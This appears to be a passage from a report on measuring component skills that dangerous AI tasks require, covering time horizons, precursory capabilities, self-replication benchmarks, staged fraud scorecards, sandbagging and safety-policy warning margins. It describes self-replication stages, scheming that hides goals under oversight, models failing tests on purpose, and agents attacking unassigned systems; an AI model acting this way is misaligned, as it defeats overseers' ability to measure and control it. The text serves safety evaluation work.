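METR's tasks are self-contained problems that a program can score, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that such tasks are too unlike real work. He cites limits that METR itself had listed, including that agents never have to deal with other agents and that few tasks penalize mistakes. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The shortage of tasks that penalize mistakes matters for the first row of the table, because a mistake in front of security staff can end the attack.

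The human times are uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from one another. So METR's data are better evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether an agent can manage a particular ten-hour attack.

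Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who watched only the horizon could mistake the first step for a sudden gain in ability.

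Horizons estimated from records of real work are much shorter than those estimated from benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to estimate 80 percent horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments.

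Part of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's testers didn't know the projects they worked on, while a company's researchers know their own code well and might do the same job up to ten times faster. That would still leave a three- to fourfold gap, which messier work could explain.

OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October. On tasks half as long, it was 46 percent in October. If success keeps changing with task length at that rate, agents would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of roughly a quarter of an hour, which is close to Naam's figure. So an agent can finish many half-day tasks and still be unreliable on short ones.

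### Error recovery and reliability

Developers have no standard score for how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes, so they have to infer it from long tasks, where it is hard to separate from other skills. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

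If that is right, sustained work is largely a result of the other two skills, and the table counts one improvement three times. The three gaps would then tend to close together. Even so, closing all three would make only the first danger possible, because AI research also requires judgment, which is still missing, and the last danger requires several other things that are missing too.

The evidence on recovery in 2026 is mixed. The agents that broke into AISI's hardened network tested their ideas and replaced tools that failed, but the research agents given six days to answer the questions of unpublished papers did not turn back when a direction failed. Feedback may explain the difference, because an agent knows immediately when a login fails, while a poor research idea can look promising for days. Agents also often still needed someone else to get them back on course. More than half of the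 successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, whose figures run to July.

The natural measure of reliability is the horizon at a very high success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. The curve from 2025 would put it at about one two-hundredth of the 50 percent horizon, or about five minutes for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. Ord called such figures deeply uncertain.

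An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent can be trusted with. METR found that on tasks that take people from 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who could find out in advance which tasks an agent always completes would have a reliable agent for those tasks, even if its average was low, and better reliability on other tasks would not improve the attacker's chances.

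### Memory and learning on the job

People get better at a new job over several months. The language models behind most agents don't permanently keep what they learn from a task, as One Useful Thing points out, and GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025. METR's time horizons hardly test learning on the job, because METR gives people and agents equally little background. When METR calls a task two hours long, it means two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

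An agent that permanently retained what it learned would be more dangerous wherever attackers can try repeatedly. If a fraud system learned from each call and shared the lesson with all its copies, its success rate would rise as it worked, and even a failed campaign would better prepare it for the next one.

Notes and files can partly make up for a lack of long-term memory. The spying group that used Claude in 2025 had software that kept track of the attack across sessions. If a fraudster can do the same, the only skill AI still lacks for the fraud in the table is operating ordinary software. Gaining that skill alone would then make one danger possible instead of none. Notes probably work better for facts, such as what a letter promised a victim, than for skills that people build through practice.

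### Operating ordinary software

Much office work consists of clicking through programs and websites. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to compare AI models' time horizons on this kind of work with those in other fields. Models had 50 percent horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and writing software. Their horizons for operating software were 40 to 100 times shorter, and were growing at a similar rate but about two years behind.

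OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of these benchmarks, traced 75 percent of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. A system with that fault might understand a task completely and still fail to press the right button, so more accurate clicking could make many tasks possible at once. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the equally weak results on another benchmark, WebArena, where agents could read a page's structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

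METR's figures imply a horizon of about two minutes in March 2025. If it had then doubled every four months, it would have reached about an hour by November 2026. METR warned that its estimate for OSWorld was very uncertain, so agents could be well ahead of this extrapolation or behind it. Agents can also avoid some clicking by writing code that controls a program directly, so improvement with the mouse matters most for steps where they can't do that, which might include a bank's payment page.

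### Why valuable gaps may close first

The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that progress in early electrical systems often stalled on a single technical or social problem. He called such a problem a *reverse salient*, a term for a part of a battle line that has fallen behind the rest. In a December 2025 essay on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick applied the idea to AI. He argued that AI companies concentrate their efforts on bottlenecks, and gave mathematics as an example of a skill that improved rapidly once it became an obvious barrier.

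His main example is slides. AI systems had been able to pick out the main points of a document for over a year, but they had to build each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released an image model that could draw legible text, its NotebookLM program began to draw each slide as a single picture. Better images improved presentations because AI systems could already do the harder intellectual work and drawing was the last missing skill. The gap didn't close completely, since users couldn't edit the pictures.

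All five shared skills in the table are useful in ordinary work, so developers have strong commercial reasons to supply them. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. People who value agents this much will pay for ones that need less supervision. Skills that only criminals want have no comparable market, so the missing skills that hold back several dangers may arrive sooner than those that hold back just one.

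Commercial value alone doesn't guarantee rapid progress, however. METR estimated that Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its horizon, although a driverless car would be very valuable. Developers also want permanent memory, which Mollick thought might be harder than researchers expect.

Skills that a program can't check are also likely to lag, however valuable they are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests of such skills that METR added in November. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, a program can often check whether an agent submitted a form or repaired its own code. Agents are therefore likely to get better at recovering from errors in software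 and operating ordinary programs before their research judgment improves.

AI systems may also speed up the work of closing these gaps. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. But according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

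Both readings are compatible with agents still lacking judgment. People were directing the research, so agents could speed it up without being able to do it alone. But if agents help people find and fix the agents' weaknesses, the other gaps in the table may close faster than past trends suggest.

### Do skills rise together?

A developer can also give a model a missing skill without trying to, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos Preview's skill at attack. Carlini and colleagues add that the same general improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws. If their account is right, a company that wants a model to program better may also make it better at attack, and could find it hard to separate the two skills.

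How often one skill lags behind the others depends on how closely skills are linked. *Factor analysis*, a statistical method for studying these links, looks for a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain scores on many tests. If models that did well on one test did well on all of them, a single factor would explain nearly all the differences in their scores, and a lagging skill would be unusual. If the scores fell into several separate groups, a model could be excellent in one group and stay poor in another.

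General scores predict some specific skills. Naam notes that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch AI's general capabilities index went with a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so two skills can rise together even if neither helps the other. A factor analysis that pools old and new models therefore can't show whether one skill helps another. Researchers would learn more by training a model on one skill and measuring whether another improves.

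Liu and colleagues describe research on how such links might arise. One theory implies that a model's individual skills and its ability to combine them improve together as it gets better at predicting text. Another holds that models learn separate skills one by one, in whatever order most improves their predictions, and that the smooth curve of overall improvement hides the sudden arrival of many skills. A single missing skill should be rare under the first theory but could be common under the second. Other work has found that practice on one skill can reduce the data needed to learn another, so some skills may be linked and others not.

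In METR's comparison of fields, most of the time horizons were growing at broadly similar rates, but from very different starting points. If two skills both double every four months and one starts 50 times lower, it will reach any given level almost two years after the other. Skills can therefore improve at the same rate and still reach the level a dangerous task requires at different times. A task that needs both becomes possible only when the later one reaches that level.

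### Dangers that need more than skill

Some dangers would require more than the five shared skills. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability, autonomy, access and persistence as separate conditions when they discuss how an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself. A system might be able to plan an attack on a power station but have no connection to it. A novice with perfect advice about a biological weapon would still need materials, a laboratory and practical experience.

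Mollick argues that institutions become the bottleneck once AI is no longer the slowest part of a process. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take time to recruit and monitor patients, and regulators still have to review the results. Harmful projects can face similar delays, such as waiting for a supplier to deliver equipment, though criminals skip the trials and approvals.

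Skill can overcome some of these obstacles. An agent that operates ordinary software well can place orders and open accounts, and one that is good at breaking into networks can steal access that nobody would give it. An agent can also earn or steal money to pay people for physical work. Access and materials therefore depend on skill more than the table suggests, and each new skill may weaken obstacles in other columns. Physical obstacles, where someone has to hand over an object or do something with it, will probably last longest.

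People who want to cause harm can direct a system themselves, so they don't need it to have much autonomy. For them, sustained work mainly saves labour and lets one criminal run many attacks at once. A system acting alone would need a reason to act as well as the skills, and none of the five skills provides one. That is not very reassuring, because in several tests in 2026, agents attacked outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

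## Tracking component skills separately

Suppose a dangerous task needs ten skills, and one AI system has nine of them while another has none. A test of the whole task would score both systems zero. Scoring each skill separately shows the difference. It also shows how strong the first system's nine skills are, which determines how dangerous the system would become if it gained the tenth.

Researchers already score harmless work this way. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can check published claims in the social and behavioural sciences against new data. An agent passes or fails each of 39 cases. The benchmark also divides the work into three stages with 3,128 checkpoints in total, about 80 per case, so researchers can see where an attempt went wrong. ExploitBench's tiers do the same for attacks on software.

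Testers lose this detail if they reduce the table to one number. Morris and colleagues propose a "jaggedness index" to measure how unevenly a model performs. They measure how far each score is from the human average, in standard deviations of human scores, and then take the standard deviation of those distances. In their example with two tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 1.50 and Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.91, so the newer model is more even. But a model gets 0 whether it is equally bad or equally good at everything. Testers can use the index to see that the weak skills are catching up, but they still need the full list of scores to know which skill is missing.

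### Precursory capabilities

In 2024, the leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to give trusted bodies information that the developers can't publish. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposed that this information should cover component skills. Pistillo and Stix both worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and related dangers.

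They define a *precursory capability* as a "but for" skill, a simpler skill without which a certain action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to open locks, which requires skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. More basically, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. The idea comes from event trees, which engineers use to trace how an accident at a nuclear power station could develop.

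Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead to a *red line*, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They illustrate this with scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In the first zones, the system has simple abilities, such as reasoning about itself and understanding that others can affect it. In later zones, it can work out that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goals, and then it can lie about those goals in tests. Closer still to the red line, it can do this under strong oversight. They don't claim the list is complete.

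Pistillo and Stix propose that a developer tell its national AI safety institute about a precursory capability as soon as internal tests find it, before releasing the model. Most of the rules and company policies they reviewed led to disclosure at release or left the timing open. They chose the safety institutes because these have technical staff and don't compete with the companies. Most institutes also can't punish companies, which gives companies less reason to hold back. An institute would guard the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and could classify it as secret. It would then alert institutes in other countries that could keep the information safe, perhaps leaving out the sensitive details. Pistillo and Stix leave open what the public should be told.

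*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) proposes that standards bodies write a common list of precursory capabilities, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, working out a preliminary version. If an AI company then found one of the listed skills in a model, it would take safety measures it had promised in advance. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) calls skills used this way tripwires. In 2024, each company had its own list. Anthropic named eight precursors to dangerous autonomy and OpenAI named seven, and the lists only partly overlapped.

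A row of zones works well for skills that build on each other, as lying about one's goals builds on having goals. But many steps of a conjunctive task don't build on each other. In the invented fraud, being able to move money doesn't depend on being able to talk on the phone, and either skill could arrive last. A system might therefore have a skill from every zone and still lack one that the task needs. Pistillo and Stix partly allow for this by recommending that researchers eventually link the skills in a network.

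Their definition is also stricter than it looks. If a thief who can't open locks could bribe a guard instead, opening locks isn't a "but for" skill for emptying the vault. In attack-tree terms, a skill meets the definition only if it is a cut set by itself. Many of the skills that testers would want to track make an attack easier but don't meet that standard.

### Raising one skill at a time on paper

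A list of skills doesn't show which missing one matters most. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a way to look for it. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, in which they trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. The AI version includes a step called *bottleneck analysis*:

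1. Choose one aspect from a standard list. An aspect can be something the system can do, something it knows, something it has access to, or a part of society that it could harm.
2. Hold every other aspect at its present level.
3. Imagine the chosen aspect at the highest level that is plausible for this system, allowing for the resources, changes and uses it might have.
4. Ask which new harms become possible, and at what level of the chosen aspect each one first does.
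5. Write out the chain of events that leads to each harm and estimate how severe and how likely it is, using broad bands. Then move on to the next aspect.

An assessor can apply this analysis to the fraud system that can't talk on the phone by imagining improvements to one skill at a time. Better writing wouldn't make the whole fraud possible, because victims would still hang up, but better phone conversation would. The assessor can therefore find the last missing skill without suspecting it beforehand.

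Because the list includes parts of society, the analysis can also identify dangers that arise without any change in the AI system. For example, if banks stopped phoning customers to check unusual payments, a system that had always failed at fraud might begin to succeed.

The method misses harms that require two skills at once, since improving either one alone changes nothing. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a separate analysis of pairs. They don't try to cover every larger combination, because the number grows too fast. Twenty aspects form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. For larger groups, they rely on threats that people already know about or can imagine.

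The exercise also depends on judgment. An assessor who thinks AI phone conversation can't plausibly get much better will conclude there is no danger. When team members disagree, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against optimism but can't replace measurement.

### Component tests for self-replication

The UK's AISI has measured component skills of *self-replication*, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers. A system that could do this without help might be very hard to shut down. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests in its benchmark, RepliBench. They cover four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there.

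The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The best models did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with copying themselves and staying in place. AISI said that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", because the tests are simplified and a real system would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

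If success at the four stages averaged 60 percent, the product model would put the chance of completing the whole process at 13 percent at most, and only if all four stages were equally easy. With two stages at 90 percent and two at 30, the average would be the same, but the chance of completing the whole process would fall to 7 percent. AISI's remark about the later stages is therefore more informative about the danger in 2025 than the rise from 5 to 60 percent. Scores on the later stages are also the ones worth watching, because improvement there would now add the most.

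Later studies broadly agree about the systems of 2025. In *SOCK* (2025), another self-replication benchmark, eight models each attempted five tasks and succeeded in 26 of the 40 combinations (65 percent). This figure is close to AISI's, but the tasks differ, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that an AI system would have to combine several capabilities, in sequence and over long periods, to escape human control, and that current systems could not do this.

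Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help an AI system escape control. The two studies of self-replication had conflicting results, and neither showed a system copying itself repeatedly without human help despite realistic obstacles. The reviewers concluded that the gap between doing the component tasks and doing the whole thing "remains substantial". But they stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their conclusion doesn't cover the models of 2026.

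The gap seems to have narrowed since then. In May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warned that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy agents that spread by themselves. Testers have also begun to use harder conditions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a complete working copy as self-replication, and adds a test in which an automatic process keeps shutting down services.

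### A scorecard with the missing skill supplied

Scores for separate skills only predict what a system could do if it gained the missing one. Testers can check the prediction by doing the missing step themselves and letting the system do the rest.

Suppose testers stage the invented fraud, using actors as victims and accounts that hold no real money. They compare three systems, giving each a hundred attempts at every test. In the last test, a skilled tester makes the phone calls and always persuades the victim. All the numbers are invented.

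| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Writing to the victim | 95% | 95% | 70% |
| Talking on the phone | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Moving the money | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| **Average of the four skills** | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **Whole fraud, without help** | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| **Whole fraud, tester makes the calls** | 78% | 20% | 34% |

The three systems have the same average, but only Z can commit the fraud by itself. X and Y look identical until the tester makes the phone calls for them. The product model predicts that both will then succeed 81 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90). X's success rate is close enough to 81 percent that chance could explain the difference, so phone conversation is its last missing skill. If a new version of X learns to hold a phone conversation, the danger will jump.

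Y does much worse than its scores predict. About 90 of its attempts reach the payment step, but only 20 succeed there, a rate of 22 percent, compared with 90 percent when the testers measured the step separately. The transcripts show that Y keeps asking for a different sum from the one in its own letter. When the testers give it a page of notes about the letter and run the test again, it succeeds 75 percent of the time. Y was missing two skills, and the second, remembering what it had written, was not on the list.

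The test with a supplied skill measures the remaining skills together, in the order and form the fraud requires, so unlike an average, it also detects trouble combining them. If a system still fails after testers supply its weakest skill, they can supply the next weakest as well. The number of skills they have to supply before the system succeeds is a better measure of how close it is to being dangerous than any average. For the two systems that needed ten skills, the numbers would be one and ten.

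The testers should supply only what the phone step would have produced, such as the victim's agreement to pay. If the person on the phone also reminds Y of the sum in the letter, the results will no longer show the second gap.

A cheaply hired caller can be used to test how dangerous X is already. Testing X with a skilled caller instead shows roughly how dangerous it would become if it learned to talk very well. That result would overstate the danger of a next version that talked less well. If that version persuaded victims in only 60 percent of calls, X would complete about 47 percent of its frauds instead of 78 percent.

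Some published tests, such as AISI's simulated networks and most exploit tests, also do a step for the model. But they do an early step for convenience, while a test for a last missing skill has to do whichever step the model is weakest at. AISI also has two versions of a biological design task. The easier version gives the model information that it has to work out for itself in the harder one. Like system Y, the models tested could do the steps but had trouble joining them. They learned to gather the parts even in the harder version, but still struggled to produce a complete design, partly because they put the parts together in the wrong order.

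### How a scorecard can mislead

Supplying one skill reveals a gap in an unlisted skill only if the staged task requires that unlisted skill. In the example, the actors never call their bank to ask whether the payment is safe. A real victim might, and a system that couldn't handle that would be less dangerous than its 78 percent suggests. More realistic tests help, but Uuk and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for applying its results to the real world. They think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically enough, because researchers can't let a system act freely to see what happens.

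Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, because a system may do better with tools or instructions that the testers didn't think of. According to AISI, adding the best available supporting software to the best model raised its average success rate on a software engineering test by almost 40 percent in late 2024. Small underestimates at each step can add up to a large one for the whole task. If a system's true success rate is 90 percent at each of four steps but testers measure 70 percent, they will predict 24 percent for the whole task instead of 66 percent. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that failing to elicit an ability doesn't prove the system lacks it, and they expect testers to fall short more often than not. Testers can try several sets of tools for each skill and record the best result, but the system's true ability may still be higher.

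A model might also hide a skill by failing on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were doing it unprompted and found none, though it warned that its method could miss some cases. A model that hid one skill would look just like a model that lacked it, so testers should recheck a score of zero when closely related skills score highly. The test with a supplied skill gives some protection, since it shows what would happen if the zero were false, but it doesn't help if the model also fails on purpose at the other steps.

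Unknown workarounds are harder to handle, because a zero for one skill means little if the system can get past that step another way. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring whether the system achieves the purpose of each step, whatever method it uses, and by asking capable people who haven't seen the list of skills to look for other ways to complete the task.

The more accurate a scorecard is, the more useful it could be to a criminal, who would learn which single skill to buy or which person to hire. Pistillo and Stix respond to this worry by restricting access more tightly as skills approach the red line. AISI publishes stage names and success rates but withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks. However, secrecy means fewer people can notice that a skill or a route is missing from the list. It also makes it harder for standards bodies to agree on a common list, as planned, because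 many companies and countries would have to read it. One solution would be to publish the basic skills, which are useful for almost any work, but withhold from the public any result showing that a particular model lacks only one skill for a particular harm. The safety institutes and anyone who could block the missing step would still need to see that result.

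## How much warning tests can give

When testers say that a model lacks a skill, they usually mean that it failed every time they tried. A run of failures rules out less than it seems to. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, testers can rule out only rates above

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. After a hundred straight failures, it could be about 3 percent, and testers need about 300 to bring that upper limit down to 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures on AISI's simulated company network, for example, don't rule out a success rate of 20 percent.

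More attempts cost money. GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's hardened network had a median cost of $429, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $129,000. More attempts don't help if they all have the same fault. For example, if the testers' software loses half the model's commands, 300 failures show only that the model can't do the task with that software.

A careful tester will report that a model succeeds less than 3 percent of the time with the tools and budget tested, instead of reporting that it lacks the skill. At that rate, a fraudster who makes a thousand calls could still succeed up to 30 times.

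### From 2 percent to 50 percent

Suppose a system has every skill that a dangerous task needs except one, at which it succeeds 2 percent of the time. Suppose also that its odds of success at that skill double every month. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 2 percent means odds of 2 to 98, and 50 percent means even odds. The odds have to rise 49-fold, which takes 5.6 doublings, or 5.6 months. In general, if the odds double every *d* months, the time from a success rate of *p*₁ to one of *p*₂ is

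$$t = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}\right)$$

| Month | Success rate at the last missing skill | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 82% |
| 1 | 4% | 67% |
| 2 | 8% | 46% |
| 3 | 14% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 40% | under 1% |
| 6 | 57% | under 0.1% |

The success rate rises without a sudden jump in any month. But if the developer releases one version at the start and the next six months later, the public sees the rate go from 2 percent straight to 57 percent. Someone who tests each release ten times will probably record no successes with the first and five or six with the second, and may conclude that a new skill has just arrived.

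The more often people test, the more of the 5.6 months they are likely to have left to prepare. If they make ten attempts every month, they have a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one success by month three, when 2.6 months remain. The chance falls to 82 percent if they test every three months and to 18 percent if they test every six months. With six-monthly tests, if they see no success by month three, they will not learn of the skill until the system already succeeds more than half the time.

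Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week laboratory trial in 2025, so someone who tests every company's releases will get new results often. Those results can still miss a skill that a company's unreleased model already has.

Monthly doubling is only an assumption, and real rates vary widely. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR also found that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. At those rates, the odds of success on a typical task double about every five months, and going from a 2 to a 50 percent success rate would take more than two years. On the Firefox test, however, the success rate rose from 0.8 to 72 percent between two Anthropic models from early 2026, which is more than eight doublings of the odds. Someone who plans by the average trend may therefore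 expect far more warning than they will get for a particular skill.

### Safety margins

Testers can gain time by raising the alarm before a system reaches the danger level. Suppose the system's odds of succeeding at the dangerous task double every month, tests take place every three months, and safeguards take two months to prepare. The odds can then rise 32-fold in the five months between the last test that raised no alarm and the day the safeguards are ready. To be ready before the system reaches a 50 percent success rate, testers have to raise the alarm at odds of 1 to 32, or about 3 percent. At a 3 percent success rate, they need about a hundred attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success.

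In its first safety policy, from 2023, Anthropic measured its safety margin in computing power. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms), and every three months to catch gains from tools and further training. The policy also included a sixfold buffer, so that if a danger was at least a sixfold increase away, the test after a fourfold increase would come before it.

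Anthropic loosened these rules in October 2024. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so the company extended it to six months. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure. The objection to a precise figure is fair, since nobody knows how much computing power separates a model from a skill it lacks. But outsiders can't check whether a company has kept to an informal estimate, as they could with a number.

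An Anthropic employee, commenting on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, admitted that the company's tests had brought out significantly less than the models could do. The employee thought the risk was still low because the models were far from the thresholds, but this argument gets weaker as models improve and come closer to them.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. It still promises to delay development in some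 situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and can't show that the risk is contained. The policy's list of capability thresholds doesn't include cyberattacks, the area where Anthropic's models' abilities have jumped most clearly.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each level of ability it considers critical. The threshold is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If models improve too quickly for the threshold to give enough warning, the company may test more often or change the threshold. It fully assesses a new model before the first external release, except when the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. After later rounds of training, it checks for meaningful new abilities. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for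 some dangers, but not for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. The High level can therefore give early warning of the Critical one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that most set some kind of threshold.

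Testers can gain another margin through extra elicitation, which means giving a model better tools, more computing power or some additional training. They may then see today what the next version will do without help. Google DeepMind tries to apply suitable tools and computing budgets in its tests. Anthropic's early policy called for using 1 percent of computing power on elicitation, but in 2024 the company replaced this with a general aim to match the effort of likely attackers. AISI found that GPT-5.5 always solved five of its six longest attack exercises within a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. However, a larger budget can't replace a skill that only new training provides.

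A safety margin works only if a model's ability doesn't jump past it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. It suggests preparing safeguards based on forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold. The paper makes no assumption about how fast ability will grow in calendar time, because AI could speed up AI research. A gradual rise could therefore take only weeks. The assumption also covers only general ability, so a specialised skill such as writing exploits could still jump.

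### Tripwires and promises made in advance

A warning is more useful if people have decided beforehand what to do about it. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) discusses *if-then commitments*, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. The capability that triggers the promise is a *tripwire*. Karnofsky's tripwires are the dangerous abilities themselves, while Apollo Research uses the word for a component skill that appears earlier.

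Karnofsky proposes six dangers. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on making and releasing one, and helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging ones. Two others concern computer attacks, and the last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and automating or greatly accelerating AI research. To qualify, a danger must have the potential for enormous damage, such as a real chance of losses above $100 billion. Its safeguards must also be hard to prepare, because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as it suspects a risk. He suggests that fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to improve their detection before the losses grew too large.

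He pairs each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. In the meantime, testers can use tests that are easier to run, provided that a model that fails them would also fail the limit eval. A test of one required skill meets this condition if there is no workaround for that skill.

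Once a model passes the cheap test, testers can no longer rely on that test for reassurance. They then need the limit eval quickly, but a trial with novices in a laboratory can take months. If the model also passes the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, because no harder practical test remains. His tripwires are the dangerous capabilities themselves, so developers still need an earlier warning to have safeguards ready when a model reaches one.

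### How often tests would miss a threshold

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate, *r*, at each level. The testers' estimate of a system's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the danger threshold is *y*\* and the system has reached level *y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

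$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the threshold is 5, the system is at 10 and the detection rate is 0.5 throughout, the chance is e^−2.5, or about 8 percent. The table gives the results for four sets of tests. A step is the time it takes a system's danger to rise by one level.

| Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | almost zero | 0.5 steps |
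| 0.5 at every level | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | about 10% | just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.3 steps |

If the threshold lies above level 6, where there are hardly any tests, the chance of missing it is more than 80 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why testers need to build tests beyond the danger level before any system reaches it. But if they focus only on the hardest tests, they will have little idea how fast systems are approaching that level. Bova and colleagues recommend balancing harder tests with tests near the current level of ability.

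The model measures danger on a single scale, which works badly when a system lacks only one required skill. Such a system can score near zero on a scale of completed harm, then jump to 8 in one step when it gains that skill. The tests might well detect the jump, but only after the system was far past the threshold. Bova and colleagues recognise a similar problem, which is that danger may follow an S-shaped curve as general ability rises. They also warn that people under deadline pressure may dismiss a first detection as a false alarm.

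### OpenAI's ratings for computer attack

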